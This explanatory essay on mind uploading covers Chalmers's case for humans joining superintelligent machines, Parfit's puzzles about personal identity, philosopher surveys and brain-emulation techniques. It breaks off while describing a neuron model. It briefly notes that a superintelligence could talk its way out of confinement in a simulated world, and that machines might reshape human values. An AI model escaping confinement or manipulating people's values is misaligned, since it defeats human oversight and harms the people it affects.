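# Joining superintelligent machines by mind uploading, and whether gradual uploading is survival

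## Why living among superintelligent machines as equals could mean becoming one

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for moving a person's mental processes from the brain to a computer or other artificial hardware. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and nobody yet knows how. The idea interests philosophers because it bears on the old problems of what consciousness depends on and what makes someone the same person over time. It is also part of a more practical debate about the place of humans in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) connected the two debates by arguing that the best place for humans in such a world would be as superintelligent systems themselves, and that this would probably mean giving up the biological brain in the long run. If he is right, whether a person can survive uploading is a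 practical question as well as a philosophical one.

Chalmers defines three levels of artificial intelligence by comparison with people. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a superintelligence by his definition need not be conscious. A system that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

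Chalmers expects superintelligence because of an argument that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than humans at every such task could design a better machine than humans can, that machine could do the same, and so on. Chalmers thinks this will happen within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build such machines. He says the most crucial assumption is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Returns might diminish instead, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea lack support and that Chalmers's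 defence of it fails. Someone who agrees with Thorstad can still consider the argument about the place of humans, because it concerns what people should want, and what they would have to do to get it, if superintelligence came by this route or a slower one.

### Four places for humans

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He judges each by how good it would be for us. He notes that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could instead regard the replacement of humans by machines as bad for humans but good overall.

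By the self-interested standard extinction needs no discussion, and Chalmers gives it none.

Isolation means that humans go on existing with little or no contact with the machines. Perhaps the machines, the humans or both live in virtual worlds of their own. Chalmers expects many people to find this unattractive because it would resemble a society that shuts itself off and ignores progress elsewhere. This is a weak reason to reject isolation, since some communities choose roughly that life now and do not regret it. A stronger reason is that isolation would last only as long as the machines accepted it. Chalmers thinks humans almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence to a simulated world, because a system that understood human psychology well enough would find something to say that got it released.

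Under inferiority, humans and machines share a world and interact, but humans are the lesser party. Chalmers objects that this arrangement may be unworkable, because the machines will almost certainly function enormously faster than people. He also objects that it threatens to greatly diminish the significance of human lives, since a machine could have produced anything a person might discover or make, and done it sooner and better.

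That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent systems themselves. Chalmers says this could happen by enhancing the brain, or by emulating it on a computer and then enhancing the emulation. People might take either route before any other kind of AI+ exists, or afterwards with the help of machines designed to value human enhancement.

### From equality to giving up the brain

Chalmers does not number the steps that lead from a wish for equality to the loss of the biological brain. Set out in order, they are these:

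1. Humans will share the world with superintelligent machines. (A forecast, and the condition on which the rest depends.)
2. Of the places open to humans in such a world, the best is to live as the machines' peers. (Value.)
3. To be a machine's peer, a person must roughly match it in speed and capacity. (Value, since it spells out what sort of equality is worth having.)
4. A mind that keeps a biological core will at some point fall behind in speed and capacity, however much people enhance it. (Engineering.)
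5. Technology can turn a human brain into a system that has no biological core and no such ceiling. (Engineering.)
6. So humans who want to be the peers of superintelligent machines will probably have to dispense with their biological core in the long run. (Conclusion.)

Brain enhancement looks like a gentler way to become the machines' equal, so the claim that enhanced brains would fall behind needs the most defense. Chalmers takes enhancement seriously, whether through genes, drugs, surgery or education, through implants that replace or extend parts of the brain, or through surroundings so well equipped that they in effect become part of a person's mind. An enhanced person might even discover further enhancements that nobody else could have found, and so start an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers expects limits wherever a biological core remains, because living tissue processes signals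 slowly and the brain's architecture may restrict what it can think as well as how fast. He therefore suspects enhancement that preserves the core is "at best a first stage". After that, either people will "enhance" the core away or wholly new systems will overtake them.

It may seem that a fast enough implant could make up for slow tissue. Some arithmetic shows why it might not. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything in a real brain. Suppose a thought takes one second and consists of a hundred equal steps, each of which has to wait for the result of the step before. Surgeons move ninety of the steps into hardware and leave ten in tissue. If the hardware runs *k* times as fast as tissue, the thought now takes

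0.1 + 0.9/*k* seconds.

With hardware ten times as fast, the sequence takes 0.19 seconds, a little over five times faster. With hardware a thousand times as fast, it takes 0.1009 seconds, or 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast hardware would leave the tenth of a second that the tissue needs, so the sequence can never run more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Leaving 1% of the steps in tissue caps the gain at a hundredfold, and a millionfold gain requires leaving no more than a millionth of the sequence there.

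A designer could avoid the cap by having the hardware think at full speed and consulting the brain only occasionally, to set goals or approve results. The combined system would be fast, but all of its fast thinking would happen outside the brain. If the person is the brain, they have gained a superintelligent assistant without becoming superintelligent themselves. If the person is the whole system, most of their thinking has already left the brain, which is consistent with the conclusion.

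Speed matters here even though Chalmers does not count it as intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if its methods of reasoning were no better than ours. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so on these figures, a person who wanted to think at that pace could leave less than one part in 158 million of the steps in their thinking to biological tissue.

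Chalmers concludes only that humans will "probably" have to give up the biological core "in the long run" if they are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. This allows for a long period, perhaps generations, in which people with implants rank among the most capable minds, and for people who decline to compete.

Uploading alone would not make someone the equal of a superintelligent machine. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a more accurate emulation of a brain is no more intelligent. A flawless emulation of an average brain would have an average mind. Greater intelligence would have to come from faster hardware, many emulations working together, or changes to the emulation's design. Such changes raise the further question of whether the same person would remain.

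Integration may also be good for people who don't integrate, because systems that start out as humans are likely to keep the basic values of the humans they came from. Chalmers expects minor differences. For example, an emulation that values its own survival might come to favour emulations over people with brains, and designers might tamper with an emulation's values or run many emulations of one person. Emulations would also inherit the faults in human values, but people understand those faults well, and he thinks the risks may be smaller than with minds built from nothing. So he advises approaching superintelligence through human-based systems first, if they are possible. He is less sure that this path is morally best, because the alternative might produce a better species than ours.

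Michael Andregg (2026) made the same case in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the March announcement of a model of a fly's brain by the brain-emulation company Eon Systems. He argued that a human upload could run faster than real time, "keep up with AI" and retain its owner's values, memories and relationships. He contrasted this with what he called the default path, in which a few laboratories build opaque systems and everyone else hopes those systems share human aims.

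### Does the argument hold?

The preference for living as peers is open to doubt. Many people live contentedly beside others who are better than them at everything they attempt. Small children depend wholly on more capable people, and their lives are no worse for it. If superintelligent machines cared about humans above all else, life among them could be long, healthy and interesting. Chalmers allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines had human happiness as their greatest value, but says he would still much prefer a world of peers. He does not argue for this preference at any length. Someone who does not share it lacks the main self-interested reason to integrate, and facts about neurons or chips cannot supply that reason.

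A better defence of the preference is that the machines' care might not last, and Chalmers describes several ways it could fail. Designers may give the first systems good values that later systems lack, for instance because a crisis forces one system to create a powerful successor before it can get the successor's values right. A machine whose aim is to see human values fulfilled might fulfil them by changing what humans value. People would have little hope in the long run under a machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about them.

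Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being is also fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, superintelligent machines should be benign. David Hume held that a being could want anything at all, however rational it was. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. If Hume was right, humans who accept being inferior to the machines have to trust the machines to treat them well, with no way to make them do so.

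Perhaps law could enforce them. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, doubts that people need to worry so much about how far the machines' values differ from theirs. In a post titled *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommends that humans and machines keep the peace with each other through the same institutions that each group uses internally, or similar ones. Machines that rely on contracts and courts to deal with one another would then have their own reason not to weaken those arrangements by cheating people. As Chalmers reports it, Hanson likens the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep power as the young take over. The old could pay the young, under contract, to preserve certain loyalties.

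Chalmers replies that the difference in power undermines the comparison. Humans may not have enough to offer machines that could do better by taking another path, and machines may have little incentive to respect a human legal system. Even where two parties have similar motives, the law can fail the weaker one, and he cites what has happened when one human society invaded another's land. The invaders often had courts and contracts that worked well among themselves but excluded the people they dispossessed. Shared institutions protect the weaker party only while the stronger party goes on sharing them, so human safety would depend on what the machines value. Still, Hanson's point limits the argument for integration. If the reason for becoming superintelligent is safety, good institutions are another way to get it, and people who had uploaded themselves would need institutions too. But institutions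 would not address the concern that a life among superiors would matter less, because they could protect humans without making them equals.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce (2012) disputes the need to leave biology behind. He holds that humans, whom he calls "recursively self-improving organic robots", will edit their own source code and gradually reach superintelligence in biological form. Chalmers does not rule this out. He says only that speed limits on biological processing are likely and that architectural limits "may well" exist.

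The architectural limits look easier to overcome than the limit on speed. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on a forager's diet, and people who edit genes need not respect either constraint. But the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly a hundred metres a second, and genes that improved on this a millionfold would have to build something other than nerve. The biological route could therefore plausibly lead to very intelligent minds that are still much slower than machines. To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, a remark that takes ten seconds to say would seem to last nearly four months. The machine could listen and reply with a small part of its attention, but it is difficult to see how the two could work on anything as equals.

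The engineering steps are therefore better supported than the steps about value. But the conclusion also rests on a separate assumption, that the person survives uploading. Technology might turn a brain into a system with no biological core that is the equal of any machine, yet if the process kills the person whose brain it was, that person has only left behind a capable successor. Whether the person survives may depend on how the uploading is done, because there is more than one procedure.

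### The kinds of uploading

An upload is the system that results from mind uploading. "Moving" a mind into a computer is a convenient phrase that should not be taken to settle whether the person goes along. In most proposals, the upload is a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and causal workings at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons or something finer. Chalmers's argument that emulation will lead to AI requires only enough detail to reproduce the brain's behaviour approximately.

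He lists six kinds of uploading. They are easier to keep apart as answers to three different questions.

| Question | Kinds of uploading |
|---|---|
| How fast does it happen? | Gradual: artificial equivalents replace the brain part by part while it keeps working. Instant: the whole brain is replaced or copied in one step. Delayed: a scan comes first, and somebody activates the upload later. |
| What happens to the original brain? | Destructive: the process destroys it. Nondestructive: the process leaves it alive. |
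| What is the source? | A brain, in all the kinds above. Records, in reconstructive uploading, which builds the upload from such things as scans, recordings and writings. |

Uploading procedures differ in whether they are destructive, gradual or delayed, and these features can combine in various ways. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, a book chapter taken from the earlier paper, describes some candidates. Technicians might freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model. That would be destructive, and also delayed if they stored the data for some time before running the model. Alternatively, tiny robots might enter a living brain, attach themselves to single neurons, learn to simulate them and then replace them one by one. That would be gradual, and it would have destroyed the original brain by the end. The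 procedure could in principle be nondestructive if the robots learned to simulate the neurons without replacing them. A scanner that worked from outside the skull, as functional magnetic resonance imaging does, would also be nondestructive, but it would need enough resolution to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses. When he wrote the chapter, Chalmers did not expect such a scanner in the near future.

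Unlike other methods of uploading, reconstruction from records does not need a brain at the time of uploading. The person may have died long before, leaving only the records others had stored. In that case, there is no working brain to replace gradually, destroy or leave intact.

Chalmers assumes that the uploading in these cases is done perfectly, to avoid arguing each time about whether the technicians made mistakes. For each neuron in the original brain, and for any smaller or non-neural part that affects how the brain works, the upload has a computational element that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, when light reaches an artificial eye, activity passes through counterparts of the optic nerve, the relay station behind it and the visual cortex, until the upload moves a robotic or virtual arm just as the original would have moved a real one. Chalmers calls such an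 upload a functional isomorph of the brain, meaning a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the original's parts, whatever they are made of.

Functional isomorphism is a stricter requirement than emulation. A model can roughly reproduce someone's behaviour and still differ inside in ways that might matter, whereas a functional isomorph has the same causal organisation down to the level of the chosen parts. Whether a computer could be one is an open question. If some neurons respond to their inputs in a way that no computation can reproduce, no program will be a functional isomorph of a brain that contains them. Chalmers assumes that functional isomorphs are possible so that he can ask what else would be true of them. The definition covers only what the parts do to one another, so it leaves open whether the system feels anything and who it is.

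### Two questions in one

A person deciding whether to upload will want to know whether they will survive. Chalmers divides this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

You are conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be you, as when you see, hear or feel pain. If the upload has no experiences, it hardly matters how well it keeps up with the machines. It may tell your jokes and remember your friends, but arguably you no longer exist, or exist only as a sort of zombie. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, so no upload could be. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, and an upload that is a functional isomorph of your brain has that organisation by definition.

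Even if the functionalists are right, the question of identity remains open, as Chalmers shows with an imaginary twin. The twin's brain and body match mine molecule for molecule, so he is a functional isomorph of me and has the same kind of experiences. Yet if someone kills me and spares him, I die. It might console me a little that he lives on, but I would not call it my survival. An upload could be fully conscious and sincerely believe that it had my childhood, yet be related to me only as this twin is.

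## What a person needs in order to survive, tested on the teletransporter and the divided brain

The twin in Chalmers's example is exactly like me, but he is not me. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but there are still two of them. If I paint one red, it is no longer exactly like the ball it was yesterday, but it is the same ball. Someone who says that a friend is "not the same person" since an accident means that the friend's character has changed, not that the friend is dead. People who worry about whether they will be alive next year are worrying about numerical identity.

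Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if any two systems with the same causal organisation must share it. Being a computer is an organisational invariant because a simulated computer is still a computer, but being wet is not, because a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The twin example shows that being me is not an invariant either, so proving that an upload has exactly my brain's organisation would not prove that the upload is me. The example doesn't rule out that the upload is me, though, because nothing in my twin's mind came from mine, whereas an upload would seem to remember my childhood because I had that childhood. Perhaps likeness together with the right causal history is enough.

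### The teletransporter

Parfit imagines a man who travels from Earth to Mars by pressing a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while it records the exact state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like his. About an hour after the man pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars who seems to remember pressing it, and who has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls him the Replica.

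Some people think this machine is a fast way to travel. Others think the man died on Earth and the machine made somebody else exactly like him. Chalmers calls the first view optimistic and the second pessimistic, and uses the same words for the corresponding views about uploading. The teletransporter makes another living body, while an upload reproduces only the causal organisation, in a different material. But Chalmers thinks the two procedures raise closely related questions for anyone who grants that uploads can be conscious.

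Later in the story, the man tries a new scanner that does not destroy his body. He walks out of the booth and learns that he can talk to himself on Mars by video, but also that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Trying to console him, the Replica says that he loves the man's wife, will help bring up the children, and can finish the book the man is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. Here the Replica seems clearly to be someone else, since he feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. Parfit thinks that having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the Replica is another person, so he rejects the natural conclusion that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. His main argument comes from the divided brain.

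Some philosophers distrust such stories. W. V. Quine warned that our words may have no settled meaning in circumstances so unlike those we developed them for. Parfit replies that most of us react strongly to these cases, and that our reactions are about what would happen to us, not how to use a word. This is a good reason to use the cases to find out what people believe about themselves, but it does not show that those beliefs are true. Parfit goes on to argue that some are false.

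### Psychological continuity

Optimists about the teletransporter usually rely on a theory that descends from John Locke, who thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. Locke's version is too strict, since it implies that nobody ever did anything they have since forgotten. Parfit also counts other links, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief or character trait. He suggests that two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half the number of direct links that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. He calls overlapping chains of strong connections psychological continuity. A woman of sixty may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but the two are psychologically continuous because each day of her life is strongly connected to the next.

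He needs the chains because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. The woman is strongly connected each day to herself the day before, but today she is not strongly connected to herself at twenty. So identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, though it might consist in continuity.

It also matters how the continuity comes about. Suppose a fall knocks a climber unconscious, and her companion later tells her what he shouted just before she fell. Years afterwards she seems to remember the shout. She may well have heard it, but Parfit says that she is not remembering it, because her apparent memory comes from the companion's story. He distinguishes three versions of the theory according to which causes they allow:

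- On the narrow version, continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain.
- On the wide version, any reliable cause will do.
- On the widest version, any cause at all will do.

On the narrow version, the traveller dies because his brain never reaches Mars. He survives on the other two versions because his experiences cause the Replica's memories by an unusual but reliable route.

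Parfit defends the wider versions by comparing the Replica to someone with artificial eyes. If the eyes gave a blind person experiences that matched what was in front of them, we could argue about whether the person was really "seeing", but what they had would be just as good. An objection in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that causes sometimes matter a great deal. If someone says something kind to you, you care whether they say it out of love or to avoid hurting your feelings. The objection seems right about affection, which we value partly for where it comes from. Sight is different, because we use our eyes to find out what is there, and a substitute that gives us the same information is as good. Whether survival is more like sight or affection is close to what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about, so the comparison with eyes cannot settle their disagreement.

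### The divided brain

Surgeons have sometimes cut the connections between the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. Each hemisphere then receives only what is in the opposite half of the visual field. Parfit describes a simplified version of the tests psychologists have run on these patients. A patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, with a question on each half asking which colour he can see. He writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit concludes that such people have two streams of consciousness, and that in each stream they are unaware of the other.

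He then imagines going further:

1. Surgeons move a man's whole brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain is beyond repair. Parfit says that the man survives, and that getting a new body is only the limiting case of getting a new heart and lungs.
2. People have survived strokes and injuries that put one hemisphere out of action. So half a brain can be enough.
3. The man would therefore survive if the surgeons moved one hemisphere into a new body and destroyed the other. (Parfit assumes that each of this man's hemispheres has the full range of abilities.)
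4. Now suppose that the man is one of triplets, that his body is failing and that both of his brothers have fatal brain injuries. The surgeons put one of his hemispheres into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each has the man's character and seems to remember his life.

Philosophers call this fission, a case in which one person is continued by two later people with equally good claims to be that person. Parfit calls one of them Lefty, and this report calls the other Righty. The man survives as neither, as Lefty alone, as Righty alone, or as both.

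He cannot be identical to both. If M is the man, L is Lefty and R is Righty, then

if M = L and M = R, then L = R.

But Lefty is not Righty. They are in different places with different experiences, and one could die while the other lived. So the man is identical to at most one of them. Picking Lefty would be arbitrary, because the man is related to Righty in the same way. He therefore seems to be neither. But he would have survived as Lefty if the surgeons had thrown the other hemisphere away, and, as Parfit points out, it is very strange to suppose that he dies because they did more to save him.

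Lefty and Righty are not a single person with two bodies and a divided mind, in anything like the usual sense of "person." Parfit accepts that one person can have a divided mind for a while. He imagines splitting his own mind for ten minutes in a physics exam, so that each half can try a different method, and then reuniting it to write out the better answer. But Lefty and Righty might live at opposite ends of the Earth and meet years later as strangers on a tennis court, and the single-person view implies that one man would then be playing against himself.

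The philosopher David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared a body and every experience until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This is consistent with the logic of identity, but it oddly implies that the number of people in a room today depends on which operations surgeons perform later. Parfit also questions how the two are related before they separate, because the shared stage of their lives is psychologically continuous with Righty's later life as well as Lefty's. So even before the operation, Lefty is related to Righty's future in the way that seemed to matter, although on Lewis's account Righty is someone else.

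Parfit draws a different conclusion. If the surgeons destroy the right hemisphere, the man's relation to Lefty is as good as ordinary survival. Saving that hemisphere doesn't change this relation. It only means that somebody else wakes up in another bed, which cannot remove whatever made it worth waking up as Lefty. So the man's relation to Lefty still contains everything that matters in survival, even though he is not Lefty. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls relation R, rather than identity. A person can have relation R to two future people at once.

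Parfit thinks the question of which person the man becomes is then empty. He compares the man's division to that of the French Socialist Party, which split in two in 1881. Someone who knew enough about where the members went and what they did afterwards could know exactly what happened without deciding whether the old party had ended or had carried on as one of the new ones. He thinks the same is true of the man and his two successors.

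Parfit admits that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but he considers this obstacle only technical. He adds that the division of a stream of consciousness, the one part of the story that might have been impossible in principle, has already happened. His claim that a second survivor takes nothing away is more open to objection, since Lefty and Righty would both expect to go home to the same wife and the same job. Having such a rival would be a serious problem, but it would not make the operation nearly as bad as death.

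If Parfit is right, people who hope to join superintelligent machines by uploading have less to fear and less to gain. Ralph Stefan Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, points out that they usually want to be there themselves to enjoy the result. That wish makes most sense if identity is a deep fact that matters greatly. But the usual reason for thinking that uploading preserves identity is that a person is only a pattern of psychological or physical facts, and Parfit argues that on that view identity does not matter. He still thinks it reasonable to care that someone in the future will have your memories and carry out your plans. By Weir's account, though, he thinks this concern should be more modest than people's ordinary concern for their own survival. Parfit's claim that a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival may therefore be less comforting than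 it sounds, because part of his point is that ordinary survival involves less than we thought.

### The rival theories

The serious theories of survival lie between two extreme views that have few defenders, if any. On one, a person survives only as long as they keep exactly the same matter, so losing a molecule from the brain would be fatal. On the other, having the same sort of conscious states is enough, so it should make no important difference to me whether someone kills me or my twin.

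| Theory | What survival requires | Teletransporter | Divided brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, wide or widest | Psychological continuity, by any reliable cause or by any cause, with no rival | Survival | He is neither person |
| Psychological, narrow | Psychological continuity by its normal cause, with no rival | Death | He is neither person |
| Biological, brain version | Enough of the same living brain, with no rival | Death | He is neither person |
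| Biological, organism version | The same living organism | Death | He is neither person |
| Closest continuer | A later being who is more closely related to him than any other, and closely enough | Survival, if the Replica is close enough | He is neither person, because there is a tie |
| Further fact | Something over and above physical and mental continuity | Either | He could be one of them or neither, and nobody could find out which |

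The biological theories are the main source of pessimism about teletransporters and uploads. Parfit mentions Christians who insisted on burial because they believed that if their ashes were scattered, even God could make only a replica of them. The philosopher Eric Olson and others hold that each of us is a human organism. Olson argues that wherever you are, there is an animal that has your brain and seems to think your thoughts. If you were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers where you are. Clas Weber reports in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that Olson also holds that a thing can exist in the future only if causes within it bring about its later existence, which philosophers call immanent causation. An organism that a scanner has destroyed can no longer do this.

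The organism view conflicts with what most people think about brain transplants. If surgeons put your brain into another body, most people think you wake up in that body. On Olson's view, donating your upper brain is like donating your liver. You don't go with the organ, and the person who wakes up is the recipient, who now has your memories. Olson can reply that people are confusing what they care about with where they would be. You might have every reason to care about the person who gets your brain even if that person isn't you. This is a good reply, but it depends on Parfit's claim that what matters in survival can be preserved without identity. Someone who accepts that claim can't refuse the teletransporter just because they are an organism that would die. They would also need a reason to think that this death was bad for them.

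The brain version and the narrow psychological version avoid the problem with transplants because, on both, the person goes where the brain goes. But they make survival depend on a particular piece of tissue, even where another cause would produce the same mental life. Their defenders can cite the climber, whose apparent memory is not a memory because it has the wrong cause. The parallel is not very close, though, because her companion's story could have planted the same belief even if he had never shouted, whereas the scanner would have recorded different memories if the traveller's life had gone differently.

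Another difficulty for all the psychological versions is that identity cannot branch. Parfit therefore adds the condition that nobody else is also continuous with the original person, which the table shortens to "with no rival". (Parfit (1993) explains in *The indeterminacy of identity* that continuity is transitive only in one direction in time, so Lefty does not become continuous with Righty through the man they both came from.) But on the wide versions, this condition gives a strange result in the Branch-Line Case. Both the man on Earth and the Replica are continuous with the man who pressed the button, so strictly speaking he is neither of them, and he stops existing when the machine on Mars finishes making the Replica.

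Closest-continuer theories, which Robert Nozick developed, avoid this. The man on Earth has the old brain and body as well as the old memories, so he is the closest continuer. If the scanner had destroyed his body, the Replica would have been. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable, because it makes my survival depend on facts outside me. Whether the person on Mars is me could depend on whether a scanner millions of miles away destroyed my old body. Defenders can reply that any theory that bases identity on a continuity that can branch will have the same problem, as Weir's account of the psychological theory shows. They can also accept Parfit's conclusion and say that outside facts affect only whether we call the person "me", not whether what matters is preserved. But then people can no longer use the theory to decide what to hope for or fear.

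Believers in a further fact, such as Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne more recently, can avoid all of this. Many of them think each person is or has a soul, though Parfit notes that someone could believe in the further fact without believing in souls. Their view fits how people ordinarily think about the future. In Weir's example, you are about to have half of your brain replaced with circuits. It is natural to think that either you will experience waking up afterwards or somebody else will, and that there is no third possibility.

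Parfit objects that there is no evidence for such a fact. If it made the man identical to Lefty, Righty would be just as sure that he himself was the survivor, and no test could show which of them was right. A believer can rightly reply that there may be facts nobody can discover, but a fact of this kind would not help anyone decide whether to use a teletransporter or to upload. Even after watching a thousand travellers arrive on Mars, they would not know whether any of them had survived.

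### What philosophers think

Chalmers says that he has no settled view of personal identity, though he is more sympathetic to a psychological account of survival than to a biological one. In a note he reports the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. On teletransportation with new matter, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Philosophers' views of identity were a good but imperfect guide to their answers. Those who held a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%, and those who held a further-fact view favoured death by 47% to 33%.

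The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 and received complete responses from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those they invited. Of these, 35% favoured the view that a person survives the teletransporter, and 40% favoured the view that the person dies. The difference from the first survey may not mean that opinion moved much, because the organisers invited a much broader group in 2020 and counted the answers differently. When they compared similar departments across the two years, neither teletransporter answer was among the ten whose support had changed the most.

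In 2020 they also asked about uploading, and about a thousand philosophers answered. 27% favoured the view that uploading is survival, while 54% favoured the view that it is death. Most had volunteered to answer extra questions, but the split was much the same among those who received the question in their compulsory set.

Respondents were considerably less likely to say that a person survives uploading than teletransportation, and doubts about consciousness may be part of the reason. The Replica has a living brain, so few people would doubt that he is conscious. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Someone who thinks that an upload would have no experiences can call uploading death without holding any particular theory of personal identity.

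The survey question also does not distinguish between replacing the brain gradually and replacing it all at once. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives it as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A philosopher who thought that people would survive gradual replacement but not sudden replacement could have chosen either answer, or neither. The 54% who favoured death may therefore include some who would agree with Chalmers that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but we cannot tell how many.

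## Scanning a brain and running it on a computer, as tried with the fruit fly

Destructive uploading, in which technicians take a brain apart to copy it, is the kind closest to present technology. Neuroscientists already map and model the brains of small animals this way to learn how they work. In March 2026, Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. Many neuroscientists rejected the claim, and their dispute with Eon helps show what a destructive upload would require, even for a brain of about 0.04 cubic millimetres.

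### From a dead brain to a running model

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the procedure in their 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap. They also distinguished emulations from simulations, and later researchers have kept the distinction. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce the brain's causal workings. A 2026 essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, compares a simulation to a weather forecast, which approximates the atmosphere and goes wrong after some days. It compares an emulation to a program that imitates an old games console by reproducing the logic of the original hardware, and so can be trusted with any game. Someone who hopes to survive as an upload needs an emulation, because a simulation might behave like them in familiar situations without thinking as they do.

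The roadmap was largely theoretical when it appeared. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed what researchers have achieved since, and one of them wrote a companion essay, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). From their accounts, the procedure goes like this:

1. *Preserve the brain.* Technicians treat it with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
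2. *Cut it or expand it.* The finest structures in a brain are far too small for an ordinary light microscope. Technicians can cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick for an electron microscope. Alternatively, they can soak pieces of it in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue to around twenty times its original width, after which a light microscope is good enough.
3. *Image it.* Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. Expanded tissue will take fluorescent labels that show which molecules are where.
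4. *Trace the neurons.* Software follows each neuron from image to image and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several or merges two into one, and people have to correct it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.
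5. *Give each neuron a rule.* An equation states how the neuron responds to its inputs.
6. *Run the model in a body.* The body can be virtual or robotic. It supplies the model with sensations and carries out its commands.

A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but not how each neuron responds. Researchers therefore also record the activity of living brains, and use the recordings to set the numbers in the model's equations and to check the finished model. A dead brain would be enough only if researchers could predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call such prediction an unsolved challenge.

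A mistake in the early steps is also permanent. If technicians discover afterwards that a molecule they didn't label was important, they cannot go back and look for it, because they have destroyed the brain. For this reason, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, favors emulating at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before anyone tries a human one.

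### Eon's fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, posted a video on X titled "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload", according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered. In it, a virtual fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. Beside it, points of light flicker in the shape of a fly's brain. On 8 March Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Two days later Eon published a much more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

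Eon's team started from a connectome that other scientists had spent years making, and from a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had published with colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. The team had not scanned a fly. Wissner-Gross gave the model's size as 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The technical account gives about 140,000 neurons, the number in the complete connectome, and roughly 50 million connections.

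Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. In its simplest form, such a unit has a single changing quantity, a voltage *V*, which follows the equation

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*.

*I* is the total input from other neurons at that moment. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level *V*₀, at a speed set by the constant *τ*. If enough input raises the voltage to a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and every neuron it connects to receives a pulse. The size of the pulse depends on how many synapses join the two neurons. The pulse raises the receiving neuron's voltage if the sender is excitatory and lowers it if the sender is inhibitory.

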